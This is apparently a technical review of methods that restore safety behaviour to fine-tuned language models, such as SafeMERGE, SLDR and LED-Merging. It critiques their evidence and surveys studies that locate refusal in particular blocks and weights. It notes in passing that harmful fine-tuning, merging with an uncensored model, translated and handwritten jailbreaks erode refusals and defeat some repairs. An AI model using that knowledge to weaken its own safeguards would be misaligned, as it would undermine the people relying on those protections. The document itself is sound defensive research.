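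These results fit the idea that a few modules cause most of the safety loss and the cosine test finds them, but they fit equally well with the idea that merging any of many small sets of modules would be enough. *SafeMERGE*'s own settings give some reason to doubt the first explanation, since they merge at least 20 more modules after the first eight.

Evidence from a different merging method also favours the second. *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* (2026) took a merged model that was safer than its base model, put the base model's weights back into selected blocks, and tested the result on three safety benchmarks. For most of the blocks, this made the model less safe, so the improvement was spread over much of the network. When gains are this spread out, many different selections will capture some of them.

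### Why did Euclidean distance do so badly?

The only alternative selection rule that Djuhera and colleagues tested was Euclidean distance, and its results are strange:

| Model, fine-tuned on GSM8K | Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Euclidean rule | Cosine rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy (%) | 73.8 | 78.2 | 42.1 | 78.5 |
| | DirectHarm (%) | 11.3 | 28.3 | 17.4 | 8.8 |
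| Qwen-2-7B | Accuracy (%) | 58.4 | 70.1 | 45.3 | 72.9 |
| | DirectHarm (%) | 18.2 | 25.3 | 15.8 | 8.2 |

The paper explains that distance does not separate the size of a change from its direction, and so flags useful task updates as harmful. That could explain why the model lost what it learned from fine-tuning, but it does not easily explain why Llama-3.1 lost another 32 points of the maths score it had before fine-tuning. Diluting the wrong modules should push the model back towards its original maths ability, or towards the donor's, and no other defence in the paper took Llama-3.1 below 74% on this task.

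The paper does not report how many modules the Euclidean rule selected, or whether that number was set to match the cosine rule's 29. But a mismatch alone would not explain the results. If the Euclidean rule had merged far more modules, the model should have become safer than with the cosine rule, but it was less safe. If it had merged far fewer, the model should have kept its maths ability, but it did not. The model also cannot have started refusing everything, because it still gave unsafe responses to 17.4% of the harmful prompts.

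Something else probably went wrong in these runs. The merge weights may have been different, or the merged model may have stopped giving answers in the form that exact-match scoring requires. A donor that is very poor at maths could also contribute, but merging with the cosine rule used the same kind of donor without any loss. Publishing the selected modules and a few of the failed answers would probably make the cause clear.

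Until then, the comparison shows only that the cosine rule beat a procedure that broke the model. Distance may still be a reasonable way to choose modules, and *Safe Pruning LoRA* uses the distance between an update and its projection for much the same purpose.

### The missing controls

Two simple experiments would show whether the cosine test picks the right modules. One would merge the donor into 28 randomly chosen modules of Llama-2, repeated over several draws. The other would merge it into the 28 modules with the highest scores, which the method normally leaves unchanged. Djuhera and colleagues report neither experiment, nor do Hsu and colleagues for Safe LoRA.

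The reruns do not compare ρ with random selection either. Wang and colleagues ran a random control only for their own rule, which ranks blocks by how much more strongly they respond to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. When they kept 70% of the blocks in their safety adapter, choosing them by this rule gave a lower harmfulness rate than choosing them at random, with similar task accuracy. This is a good sign for selection in general, but their rule measures how the model responds to actual prompts, which ρ cannot do.

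A fine-tuning study shows why it is worth running a control with randomly chosen layers. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B on maths, adapting only some of its layers to protect its other skills. Choosing the layers by a similarity score gave 52.2% on maths and 31.8% on common-sense questions. Choosing the same number of layers at random gave 51.4% and 27.1%, which still protected common sense better than adapting every layer. So the score helped, but part of the benefit came from changing fewer layers.

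*Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) adapted 8 of the 36 blocks in a Qwen model for a scheduling task and found no benefit from guided selection. Accuracy was 39.8% with blocks chosen by their activations and 40.7% with blocks chosen at random, a difference well within the variation between runs. Without the random control, readers could have credited the guided choice with the result. Neither study measured safety, so it remains unknown whether guided selection would beat random selection in SafeMERGE.

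Ma and colleagues came closest to testing an inverted selection when they compared their own repair with a method they call SafeMERGE. Their version has no donor and deletes the updates that lie largely inside a set of safety directions, whereas the original SafeMERGE merges the ones that appear to lie outside. They applied it to Qwen-2.5-7B after merging in an uncensored model. Deleting 57 of 339 layer updates lowered the rate of harmful compliance from 46.0% to 16.5%, below the original model's 19.5%, and left maths accuracy unchanged.

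The reversed rule worked because the update that produced the uncensored model was meant to remove refusal, and 99% of its energy lay inside the safety directions. The cosine test would tend to pass such an update, as it does −V. A maths fine-tune is not meant to remove refusal, and in the same study a maths update had only about 0.1% of its energy inside those directions, so the experiment is not a fair inverted test of SafeMERGE.

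A proper control for SafeMERGE would merge randomly selected modules, using the same donor and the same α. Each random selection should contain as many query modules and as many value modules as the cosine selection, because the two types can differ in size and in typical score. With 400 prompts, the difference between two merged models with rates near 9% has a standard error of about two points, so detecting a small advantage for the cosine test would take several fine-tunes. None of this requires more training, since the task adapters and donors already exist.

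## By what other rules are layers or modules chosen for repair?

Some repairs choose parts of a model by running it on prompts, which the cosine test does not require. Others keep the comparison with V but use a distance instead of the cosine, or shrink part of every update instead of selecting modules. Only two of the papers below test the repair on parts of the model that their own rule would not select. In one, the choice of parts made little difference, and in the other, a random choice ruined the model.

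### Ranking modules by distance

*Safe Pruning LoRA* projects each task update with P, which has the same formula as the exact projector Ĉ, and measures how far the update moves:

d = ‖ΔW_f − PΔW_f‖_F

It then rescales the distances, where IQR is the gap between their 25th and 75th percentiles:

score = (d_max − d_min) / IQR(d) × (d − mean(d))

The adapters are removed from the ten modules with the highest scores, which restores their aligned weights. The adapters cover all four attention matrices in each block, so in a model with 32 blocks, 10 of the 128 modules are restored.

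If the mean and the percentiles cover all modules, as the formulas suggest, the rescaling shifts and stretches every distance equally and leaves the order unchanged. The rule then simply ranks modules by d. For a true projection, d has a simple relation to the cosine:

d = ‖ΔW_f‖_F √(1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the cosine between the update and PΔW_f. Distance therefore depends only on this cosine and the size of the update. An update of size 2 with a cosine of 0.9 has a distance of 0.87, so it ranks as worse than an update of size 1 with a cosine of 0.6, whose distance is 0.80.

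The relative size of the two updates may well matter. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small Gemma model to refuse jailbreaks and another to grade how harmful medical prompts are. The two updates were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.011, but the refusal update was four to five times larger in every block. An equal average of the two models still refused 81% of jailbreaks, compared with 88% for the refusal model, but grading accuracy fell from 77% to 13%. Update size was not the whole explanation, because accuracy stayed near 10% after they cut the refusal data to match the grading data. In SafeMERGE, if the donor update were four times as large as the task update, a 20% share of it would change the weights as much as the remaining 80% of the task update. Neither ρ nor α accounts for this difference in size.

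The distance rule has a problem because P, like Ĉ, should leave updates to square, invertible modules unchanged. The paper computes P with a pseudoinverse, which extends the problem to modules with more columns than rows. In the Llama models it tests, every attention module should therefore have a distance of zero, and the ranking should reflect only rounding error.

As with Ĉ, the matrix the software computed did much more than that. One variant, SRLoRA, selects the same modules but replaces their updates with PΔW_f instead of deleting them. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that drew no refusal phrase after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples.

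| Model | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | Distance rule, projected | Distance rule, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.2 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.2 | 22.5 | 9.4 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.6 | 23.5 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 9.3 | 70.5 | 33.6 | 29.7 | 25.6 |

Projecting an update worked almost as well as deleting it, which suggests that the computed P removed most of the update. If so, d is close to the update's size, and the rule mostly selects the modules that fine-tuning changed most.

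These results are hard to reconcile with those of Djuhera and colleagues, whose Euclidean rule severely damaged Llama-3.1's maths performance. Here a similar rule did slightly better than the cosine test on all four models, with ten modules selected each time, and it caused no loss of task skill on three of them. This adds to the suspicion that something other than the choice of modules went wrong in Djuhera and colleagues' Euclidean runs.

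Small differences in this paper deserve little weight, though. It reports an average harmfulness of 0.79 for one repaired model, which is below the scale's minimum of 1. Pruning 20 modules instead of 10 also made Llama-2 less safe, raising the share of prompts it didn't refuse from 6.9% to 8.6%, even though each deletion brings the model closer to the aligned one.

### Shrinking parts of every update

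CSULoRA avoids choosing modules altogether. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues use their projections onto V's main output directions (P_L) and main input directions (P_R) to split each task update into four parts:

- **Inside both:** P_LΔW_fP_R
- **Inside the output directions only:** P_LΔW_f(I − P_R)
- **Inside the input directions only:** (I − P_L)ΔW_fP_R
- **Outside both:** (I − P_L)ΔW_f(I − P_R)

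The first part stays as it is. Each of the others shrinks by a factor that depends on its energy, E_b:

γ_b = 1 / (1 + E_b/E_ref)

E_ref = E_inside both + 0.05 E_total

If the part inside both sets holds half of the energy and one other part holds the rest, the other part keeps 52% of its size. It keeps 14% if the part inside both sets holds a tenth of the energy, and 5% if that part holds none. The corrected update can have a higher rank than the original adapter, so the last step reduces it to the original rank.

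The formula shrinks a part more if it is larger, regardless of which of the three it is. For a random update, if each projection keeps 70% of the directions on its side, the inside part has 49% of the energy, each mixed part has 21%, and the part outside both has 9%. The mixed parts keep 72% of their size and the outside part keeps 86%. The outside part shrinks the least, even though it has no overlap with V's main directions and should be the most suspicious under the method's own reasoning.

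The table compares CSULoRA with other repairs of the same two fine-tuned models. The "attack success" columns give the percentage of AdvBench requests that the model did not refuse. The "utility" columns give the average score on IFEval, which tests the skill that the fine-tuning was meant to improve.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: attack success | Llama-3.2-3B: utility | Gemma-3-4B: attack success | Gemma-3-4B: utility |
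|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 2.7 | 73.6 | 2.5 | 76.5 |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 60.6 | 83.0 | 48.9 | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA, τ = 0.5 | 62.1 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 85.1 |
| Safe Pruning LoRA, 10 modules | 52.3 | 81.2 | 50.2 | 86.8 |
| RESTA | 5.2 | 66.5 | 6.5 | 63.6 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 85.8 |

Safe LoRA failed on Llama, but its test must have selected some modules for repair, because utility fell by two points. Repairing those modules seems to have made the model somewhat less capable without restoring any refusals.

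Safe Pruning LoRA barely helped on either model, although it had beaten Safe LoRA in the paper that introduced it. The fine-tuning data here contained 1,000 unsafe examples instead of 100, and the number of modules stays fixed at ten even when the damage is greater. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues ran both rival methods at default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

CSULoRA was the safest on both models, but on Llama it lost 40% of the utility gained in fine-tuning. The comparison uses a single training run per model and a list of refusal phrases, which cannot distinguish a harmful answer from a useless one. It also lacks a control that shrinks every update by one fixed factor, so it does not show whether the four-way split matters or whether any similar reduction would have worked.

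### Counting refusals

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, choose blocks by their effect on refusals. Adapting an earlier probe, they multiply all the attention and MLP weights in one block of the aligned model by 1 + a, then by 1 − a, and leave the other blocks alone. Each time they count refusals on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "kill time". If c⁺ and c⁻ are the two counts, the block's score is

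κ = max over a of (c⁺ − c⁻)/a, with a = 0.1 or 0.2

A positive score means that strengthening the block makes the model refuse more, and a negative score means the model refuses less. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring blocks can have opposite effects. Block 13 (counting from 0) has the highest score (+200), and block 12 has the lowest (−185).

Because the formula takes the maximum, it picks the larger effect for a block that increases refusals but the smaller one for a block that reduces them. A block that scores +50 at a = 0.1 and −200 at a = 0.2 gets +50, so the rule can miss a block that strongly reduces refusals. The refusal counts are also rough, because they include any response with a phrase such as "it's important to", which often appears in helpful answers.

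After fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues repair the model by training a new adapter on only the highest- and lowest-scoring blocks, using 100 harmful prompts with safe replies. For each new prompt, a router compares the model's activations at the highest-scoring block with stored activations for harmful and harmless prompts. If these activations are closer on average to those for harmful prompts, the router switches the adapter on. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers without it.

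The main test used Llama-3.1 fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with between 0% and 20% harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. SLDR lowered the average share of unsafe responses from 11.54% to 0.08%, while classification accuracy stayed at about 92.3%. On DirectHarm, with 10% harmful examples, the share fell from 15.75% to 1.75%.

Selection alone did not produce this combination. Zhang and colleagues removed the router in a variant with 1,500 training examples:

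| Task | Measure | Adapter always on | With router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Unsafe responses (%) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 91.4 | 93.0 |
| News topics | Unsafe responses (%) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 72.7 | 84.3 |

The adapter that makes the model safe can also reduce task accuracy, and the router protects against this. Limiting the adapter to two blocks was not enough by itself, since leaving it on lowered accuracy on news topics by 11.6 points.

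They also tried training the adapter elsewhere. Without any repair, the share of unsafe responses was 3.2% for Qwen-2.5 and 49.4% for Mistral.

| Blocks with the recovery adapter | Qwen-2.5: unsafe (%) | Mistral: unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring block only | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Highest-scoring block only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Other blocks | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Zhang and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that training both chosen blocks is essential. On Mistral, training the other blocks removed all but 0.2 points of a 49-point safety problem. Training the chosen blocks worked better on Qwen, but training only the highest-scoring one worked just as well. The reported percentages come in steps of 0.1, which suggests about 1,000 prompts, so the gap between 0.9% and 0.2% is about seven responses. Training on safe replies seems to restore refusals when applied to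 many parts of the network.

The router separated DirectHarm requests from news articles perfectly, but this was an easy test because the two hardly resemble each other. Disguised requests are much harder. When Zhang and colleagues translated harmful requests into Zulu, SLDR lowered the unsafe rate only from 66.8% to 61.5%. On a set of handwritten jailbreaks, it lowered the rate from 18.2% to 15.5%, still above the original aligned model's 12.9%.

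### Choosing directions or individual weights

Three related methods select something smaller than a module. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF* (low-rank safety subspace fusion), select output directions within every module. They fine-tune the aligned model on 500 harmful answers and reverse the sign of the resulting change to get a safety update, ΔW_s. They then run the aligned model on 128 harmful prompts with refusals and find the main directions of each module's output. The repair adds only the part of the safety update that lies along those directions:

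ΔW_f → ΔW_f + αP′ΔW_s

Here α is the strength of the addition and P′ is a projection that can give extra weight to the strongest directions. The number of directions varies by module. Zhou and colleagues keep adding directions until the sum of −p_i log p_i reaches a set fraction of its total, where p_i is the share of the output's energy along direction i.

They interpret a module that needs few directions as one that encodes safety densely. By this measure, query modules are densest in the early blocks of Llama-3.1, and attention output modules are densest in the later ones. But the measurement uses only harmful prompts, and a module whose output is concentrated in a few directions for any text would also look dense. A comparison with harmless prompts is needed to show whether the density is specific to safety.

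After full fine-tuning on medical dialogues, Llama-3.1 refused 11% of AdvBench requests. LSSF raised this to 99%, while BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference answers, fell only from 0.44 to 0.42. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on jailbreak examples. The whole safety update cut its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, from 68.3 to 20.0. Adding only the projected part left the score at 68.5 and increased resistance to jailbreaks by the same amount. This seems to conflict with the finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that safety has no separate subspace. However, Zhou and colleagues did not test a random projection of the same rank or a scaled-down version of the whole update, either of which might also have preserved the BBH score.

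Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, select individual weights, which they call neurons. They score each weight w by the average of

|w × ∂L/∂w|

where L is the model's loss on example answers. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They keep a weight's update only if the weight scores highly in both the base model and the fine-tuned one. If two tasks claim the same weight, neither gets to change it.

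Their method merges separate safety and task models that share a base, so it is not purely a repair. With Mistral, the merged model complied with 16% of HarmBench requests, compared with 55% for the instruct model and 46% for the maths model. It solved 50% of GSM8K problems, compared with 75% for the maths model. Without the rule for contested weights, its maths score rose to 73%, but its harmful compliance rose to 63%.

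Choosing weights at random gave a model that could no longer follow instructions and solved only 26% of the maths problems. This is the clearest evidence in any of these papers that selection matters, but random selection may also have kept fewer of the updates than selection by importance. If 40% of each model's weights were drawn independently at random, only 16% would be in both sets. Sets chosen by importance scores in two related models should overlap much more, which would leave more of the updates in place.

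Ma, Liu and colleagues also found that safety and task weights overlap more in attention than in the MLP of Llama-3-8B. If that holds for other fine-tunes, restricting adapters to query and value modules, as Djuhera and colleagues do, concentrates both the damage and the repair in attention, where safety and task weights are hardest to separate.

An earlier method, SOMF, learns which weights to keep. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, multiply each entry of the task update by a mask m between 0 and 1 and add the result to the aligned weights:

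W = W_aligned + m ⊙ ΔW_f

They train the mask on pairs of safe and unsafe responses so that the merged model prefers the safe ones. During training, random noise pushes each entry towards 0 or 1:

m = sigmoid((w + log(u/(1 − u)))/t)

where w is the trainable number for that entry, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and t controls how sharp the choice is. The mask needs as many trainable numbers as the task update has entries, so for a fully fine-tuned model it gives up much of the convenience of merging without training. In return, safety behaviour directly determines what stays.

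### Which rules consult behaviour?

| Method | What it selects | Basis for the choice | Data needed to choose | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMERGE | Modules | Direction of the task update relative to V | None | Averages the update with a donor's |
| Safe Pruning LoRA | Modules | Size and direction of the task update relative to V | None | Deletes the update |
| CSULoRA | Parts of every update | Energy inside and outside V's main directions | None | Shrinks three of four parts |
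| SLDR | Two blocks | Refusals after scaling each block | Harmless prompts with alarming words | Trains a new adapter |
| LSSF | Output directions | Module outputs on harmful prompts | Harmful prompts with refusals | Adds part of a safety update |
| LED-Merging | Individual weights | Estimated effect on the loss | Example answers for safety and the task | Keeps uncontested updates |
| SOMF | Individual weights | Preference for safe responses | Pairs of safe and unsafe responses | Removes parts of the task update |

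The first three methods choose by comparing weights, without running the model. SLDR and LSSF run the aligned model before the user's fine-tuning, so they choose the same blocks or directions for every fine-tune, regardless of what each one damaged. Only LED-Merging and SOMF use the behaviour of models that contain the task update.

A more direct rule would return one module of the fine-tuned model at a time to its aligned weights and measure how many refusals come back. For 64 modules and 400 prompts, this takes 25,600 responses. At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured for 64-token responses, generating them would take a little over two hours on one A100 GPU, plus judging time. Many single modules might have effects too small to detect with 400 prompts, so testing groups of modules might work better.

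### Do different rules choose the same layers?

Two of the papers compare the layers that different rules select. Zhang and colleagues ranked the 32 blocks of Llama-3.1-8B by the size of κ and by scores from three other defences against harmful fine-tuning:

| Method | What the score measures | Top five blocks | Shared with SLDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLDR | Change in refusals | 13, 12, 10, 8, 15 | – |
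| Panacea | Size of a weight change optimized to increase harmful loss | 11, 9, 8, 12, 17 | 2 |
| Targeted Vaccine | Size of the gradient on harmful data | 0, 18, 19, 1, 16 | 0 |
| Surgery | Divergence in attention sinks, tokens that draw heavy attention | 0, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0 |

Two random sets of five blocks would share 0.8 blocks on average, and two or more about 16% of the time. Among the top ten blocks, SLDR shares four with Panacea, four with Targeted Vaccine and two with Surgery, while chance would give about three with each. Panacea's top blocks lie in the same middle region as SLDR's, but otherwise the rankings agree no better than random ones.

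The ranking for Surgery also depends on how one treats negative scores. Zhang and colleagues ranked SLDR's scores by absolute value, but ranked Surgery's from highest to lowest. Four of Surgery's top five scores are negative, and every block below them has a more negative score. If ranked by absolute value, those five blocks would come last.

The comparison leaves out the cosine test, but *Safe Pruning LoRA* includes it, selecting ten modules by distance and ten by the cosine. The distance rule picked modules throughout the network, while the cosine test picked them mainly in the first and last blocks. The paper presents this as an advantage for distance, arguing that changing critical layers too much can harm the model, but it does not test whether either set contains the modules responsible for the damage.

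The paper's safety results suggest that the location of the modules mattered little. After the updates in ten modules were projected, Llama-2 failed to refuse 8.6% of harmful prompts with the cosine rule and 6.7% with the distance rule. The two repairs may have used different projectors, and the paper does not report how many modules the two sets share. Still, if repairing ten modules near the ends of the network and repairing ten spread throughout it restore almost the same amount of safety, a successful repair is weak evidence that safety was lost in the chosen modules.

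## Where do independent tests locate safety in the network?

Experiments that don't involve repair are a better guide to where safety is located. Several research groups have run them, and the locations they found include blocks 8–11, block 13, block 18, the last third of the network, and most of the network.

The groups used different models and ran different kinds of test. In a sufficiency test, researchers add one part of a safe model to an unsafe one and count the refusals that appear. In a necessity test, they remove a part from a safe model and count the refusals that disappear. In a readability test, they only record activations and try to predict the response from them. A block can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

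### Copying weights into an unaligned twin

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, ran the most direct sufficiency test. They copied selected weight matrices from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, then counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. They used two pairs of models:

- **The Qwen pair** has 28 blocks. The safe model is RealSafe-R1-7B, which had safety training on about 15,000 examples. Its twin is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.
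- **The Llama pair** has 32 blocks. The safe model is saferlhf_ultra_sft, a safety-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and its twin is Llama-3.1-8B.

They kept only harmful requests that the safe model refused and its twin answered. Copying nothing should therefore give almost no refusals, and copying everything should give a refusal nearly every time. Most tests used 30 requests from each of three benchmarks. For the Qwen pair, they repeated the work with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

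| Weights copied from the safe model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP modules | 61 | 33 |
| All attention modules | 8 | 2 |
| First half of the blocks | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the blocks | 44 | 7 |
| First five blocks | 8 | 0 |
| Middle five blocks | 8 | 0 |
| Last five blocks | 8 | 0 |
| MLP modules in blocks 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |

MLP weights produced 61 refusals, compared with 8 for attention weights. In the smaller tests, MLP weights also produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights on every benchmark, for both pairs.

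Part of this gap is due to size. In the Qwen design, the MLP modules hold about seven times as many weights as the attention modules, so both led to a similar number of refusals per weight. The Llama pair is better evidence for locating safety in the MLP. Its MLP modules are only about four times as large as its attention modules, but they led to 42 refusals across the three benchmarks, compared with five for the attention modules.

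The same hybrids can also show whether the safe model's refusals depend on each set of weights. A model with safe MLP weights and unsafe attention weights is almost the same network as the safe model with its attention weights reverted to their unsafe values. It refused 61 of the 100 requests, so reverting the attention weights removed about 39 refusals. Reverting the MLP weights removed about 92. Attention weights alone produce few refusals, but more than a third of the safe model's refusals depend on them. Some of those 39 lost refusals may instead be due to weights that Zong and colleagues did not copy, such as the token embeddings.

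Neither half of the network is enough by itself. In the Qwen pair, the second half produced more refusals than the first. In the Llama pair, the first half produced 30 of a possible 90 refusals, and the second half produced two.

### How strong is the case for blocks 8–11?

To find the most important depth, Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into groups of four neighbouring blocks and ran a greedy search. They copied the group that brought the most refusals, then kept adding whichever remaining group raised the count most until they had copied them all. They ran the search six times, once for each combination of model pair and benchmark, and blocks 8–11 were chosen first every time.

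The margins were tiny, though. These are the refusals that single groups brought, out of 30 requests:

| Model pair | Benchmark | Blocks 8–11 | Best other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | TwinPrompt | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen | SGXSTest | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen | AdvBench | 10 | 9 |
| Llama | TwinPrompt | 2 | 1 |
| Llama | SGXSTest | 0 | 0 |
| Llama | AdvBench | 1 | 0 |

Four of the six wins were by a single refusal. The other two were ties, which Zong and colleagues broke by counting safe answers that were not refusals.

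Zong and colleagues' results happen to show how much these counts vary by chance. The three searches on the Qwen pair end with the same model, because the order of copying no longer matters once every group has been copied. They report three results for that model on the same benchmark of 30 harmless requests, with three, three and six refusals. Its output is partly random, and this alone can change a count by more than the lead that blocks 8–11 had in any search.

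The same group came out best in all six searches, which is stronger evidence than any one of the margins. But the three searches on each pair used the same weights, so the results are closer to two observations than to six. If the best group in each pair were random, the same group would be best in both pairs about one time in eight.

The larger test supports blocks 8–11 a little more. They produced 13 refusals out of 100, compared with 11 for blocks 20–23, 8 for blocks 4–7, and between 4 and 7 for each of the other four groups. The best group produced less than twice the average of about 8. Refusal in this model seems to depend on MLP weights at many depths, with a mild peak about a third of the way through the network.

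Zong and colleagues also tested the four blocks separately in the Qwen pair and singled out block 8. Block 8 alone produced three, five and six refusals on the three benchmarks. Adding block 9 changed these to two, three and two. With 30 requests, most of these differences could be due to chance.

### Why more safe weights can mean fewer refusals

In five of the six searches, refusals fell at some point as Zong and colleagues copied more safe weights. In the Qwen pair on TwinPrompt, for example, refusals fell from 24 with six groups copied to 19 with all seven. They conclude that the effect of one group depends on which others are present.

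Some of these falls could be due to chance, and a greedy search makes such falls more likely. At each step it keeps the highest of several noisy scores, which tends to be too high. At the last step only one group is left, so this selection doesn't inflate the final score. On the 100-request test, the fall from 64 to 61 is well within the range of chance.

A large rise in refusals in the Llama pair is better evidence that the groups of blocks interact. On TwinPrompt, blocks 20–23 brought no refusals by themselves, so the search added them last. Adding them to the other seven groups raised the number of refusals from 12 to 21.

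At the previous step of that search, only blocks 20–23 and 24–27 remained. The search picked blocks 24–27 because they gave at least as many refusals, so adding blocks 20–23 instead would have given no more than 12. Leaving either group out of the complete set therefore removes about nine of the 21 refusals, although neither group produces any refusals alone. In this model, the sufficiency test points to blocks 8–11, but the necessity test shows that blocks 20–27 matter too. Zong and colleagues did not test the complete set without blocks 8–11, so the two regions cannot be compared on necessity.

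The Llama pair may also differ in more than safety. Zong and colleagues write that the safe model started from the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, but they list the other model without the word "instruct". If the other model is the pretrained version, the copied weights would have to supply the ability to hold a conversation as well as the ability to refuse. This could explain why copying single groups had almost no effect. Zong and colleagues suggest instead that the amount and variety of safety training made the difference.

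### Refusing harmless requests

Copying all the MLP weights in the Qwen pair also made the hybrid refuse 33 of 100 harmless requests. Zong and colleagues chose both the harmful and the harmless requests by keeping only those that the safe model refuses and its twin does not. The MLP weights therefore carried over about 61% of the safe model's proper refusals and 33% of its mistaken ones, but the 33% is not the hybrid's error rate in ordinary use.

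Copying blocks 8–11 led to 13 correct refusals and one mistaken one, a better ratio, but the hybrid still answered 87 of the harmful requests. In the Llama pair, copying every MLP module led to no mistaken refusals on TwinPrompt, which had only 5 harmless requests, and three on SGXSTest, which had only 18.

A transplant's main limit is that it can identify only weights that differ between the two models. A pretrained model may already be able to tell a request for malware from a request for a recipe. If safety training doesn't change the weights responsible for that ability, copying them has no effect, even though refusal depends on them.

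### Middle blocks in scaling tests

Earlier work placed safety in the middle of the network. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe a small run of neighbouring blocks that is crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. To find these blocks, they first compared the model's activations on harmful and ordinary prompts, block by block, and noted where the activations began to diverge. They then scaled the weights of those blocks and counted refusals of harmless prompts to find where the run begins and ends.

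In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) independently applied the method to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini, and could not identify the safety layers in any of them. Harmful and ordinary prompts may still start to diverge in the middle layers of these models, but the exact boundaries of the run of safety layers are not reliable.

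Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, or LARF, kept the scaling stage and looked for a single block. Theirs is the probe that SLDR later adapted, which scales one block's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and counts refusals of harmless prompts. The most sensitive block, counting from 0, was:

| Model | Blocks | Most sensitive block |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 13 |
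| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 18 |

The location differs between model designs. Block 13 is a little over 40% of the way through the Llama models, while block 18 is about two-thirds of the way through Qwen.

LARF's search began at block 11 because earlier work suggested that the first blocks have no safety function, so it could not have picked blocks 8, 9 or 10. When Zhang and colleagues later scored all 32 blocks of Llama-3.1 for SLDR, block 13 still had the largest effect, but blocks 10 and 8 were also in the top five.

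Scaling weights by 20% also changes the outputs of attention and the MLP by much more than 20%, with the larger change in the MLP. An MLP passes its input through two matrices side by side, multiplies their outputs together, and sends the result through a third. Multiplying each matrix by 1.2 makes the MLP's output about 1.7 times as large (1.2³). In attention, scaling the value and output matrices by 1.2 makes the output 1.44 times as large (1.2²), and scaling the query and key matrices also changes which tokens receive attention. Li, Li and colleagues saw many blocks behave erratically when they scaled weights by more than 20%.

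The scaling score is based only on refusals. A block could score highly because it controls refusal, or because any disturbance there changes the model's answers on every subject. Counting errors on maths or general knowledge at the same settings would help distinguish these two explanations. The prompts are also harmless, so the score measures how readily the model refuses, not how well it recognises real harm.

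Li, Li and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence for block 13. They recorded the model's activations on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and on the same requests paired with refusals. They then ranked ordinary training examples by how much closer their activations were to the compliant set than to the refusals. In Llama-3, the top 1,000 examples damaged safety more when the ranking used activations from block 13 than when it used any other block from 11 to 31.

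The ranking can also help protect a model. Li, Li and colleagues removed the 2,000 highest-ranked of 10,000 code examples before fine-tuning Llama-3.1. Afterwards, 10.3% of its responses on DirectHarm got the worst harmfulness score, compared with 14.5% when they removed examples at random. With maths examples, the rate was 14.5% either way.

This is evidence that block 13's activations contain useful information about safety, but it does not show that block 13's weights produced it. Each block adds its output to the list of numbers it receives, so the activations after block 13 also include the outputs of blocks 0 to 12.

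### A few per cent of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for safety in individual weights rather than blocks. According to Zong and colleagues' summary of the results, about 3% of the parameters and 2.5% of the ranks are critical to safety. A rank here is one of the simple pieces that add up to a weight matrix, like the pieces of V in a singular value decomposition.

Wei and colleagues scored each weight by how much removing it would change either the model's loss on refusals or the output of the module it belongs to. They took the highest-scoring few per cent and excluded those that also scored highly on ordinary prompts. The remaining weights should matter for safety and little else.

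The small percentages are weak evidence about which layers hold safety. Li, Su and colleagues explain that the method selects the same percentage of weights from every matrix, so the selected weights start out evenly spread over all blocks. Only the second step, which removes weights needed for ordinary prompts, can make the spread uneven. Wei and colleagues found that safety was easier to separate from other skills in the MLP than in attention, which matches what Ma, Liu and colleagues later found in Llama-3-8B for LED-Merging.

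The selected weights also depend on the prompts used to find them. Li, Su and colleagues ran the search with ten sets of safety data and measured the overlap as the number of weights in all ten selections, divided by the number in at least one. An overlap of 1 would mean ten identical selections. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the ranges cover different selection percentages:

| Method | Overlap of safety weights | After removing weights needed for ordinary prompts |
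|---|---|---|
| Effect on the model's loss (SNIP) | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Effect on a module's output (Wanda) | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
| Effect of removing a whole row or column (SafeNeuron) | 0.62 | 0.16 |

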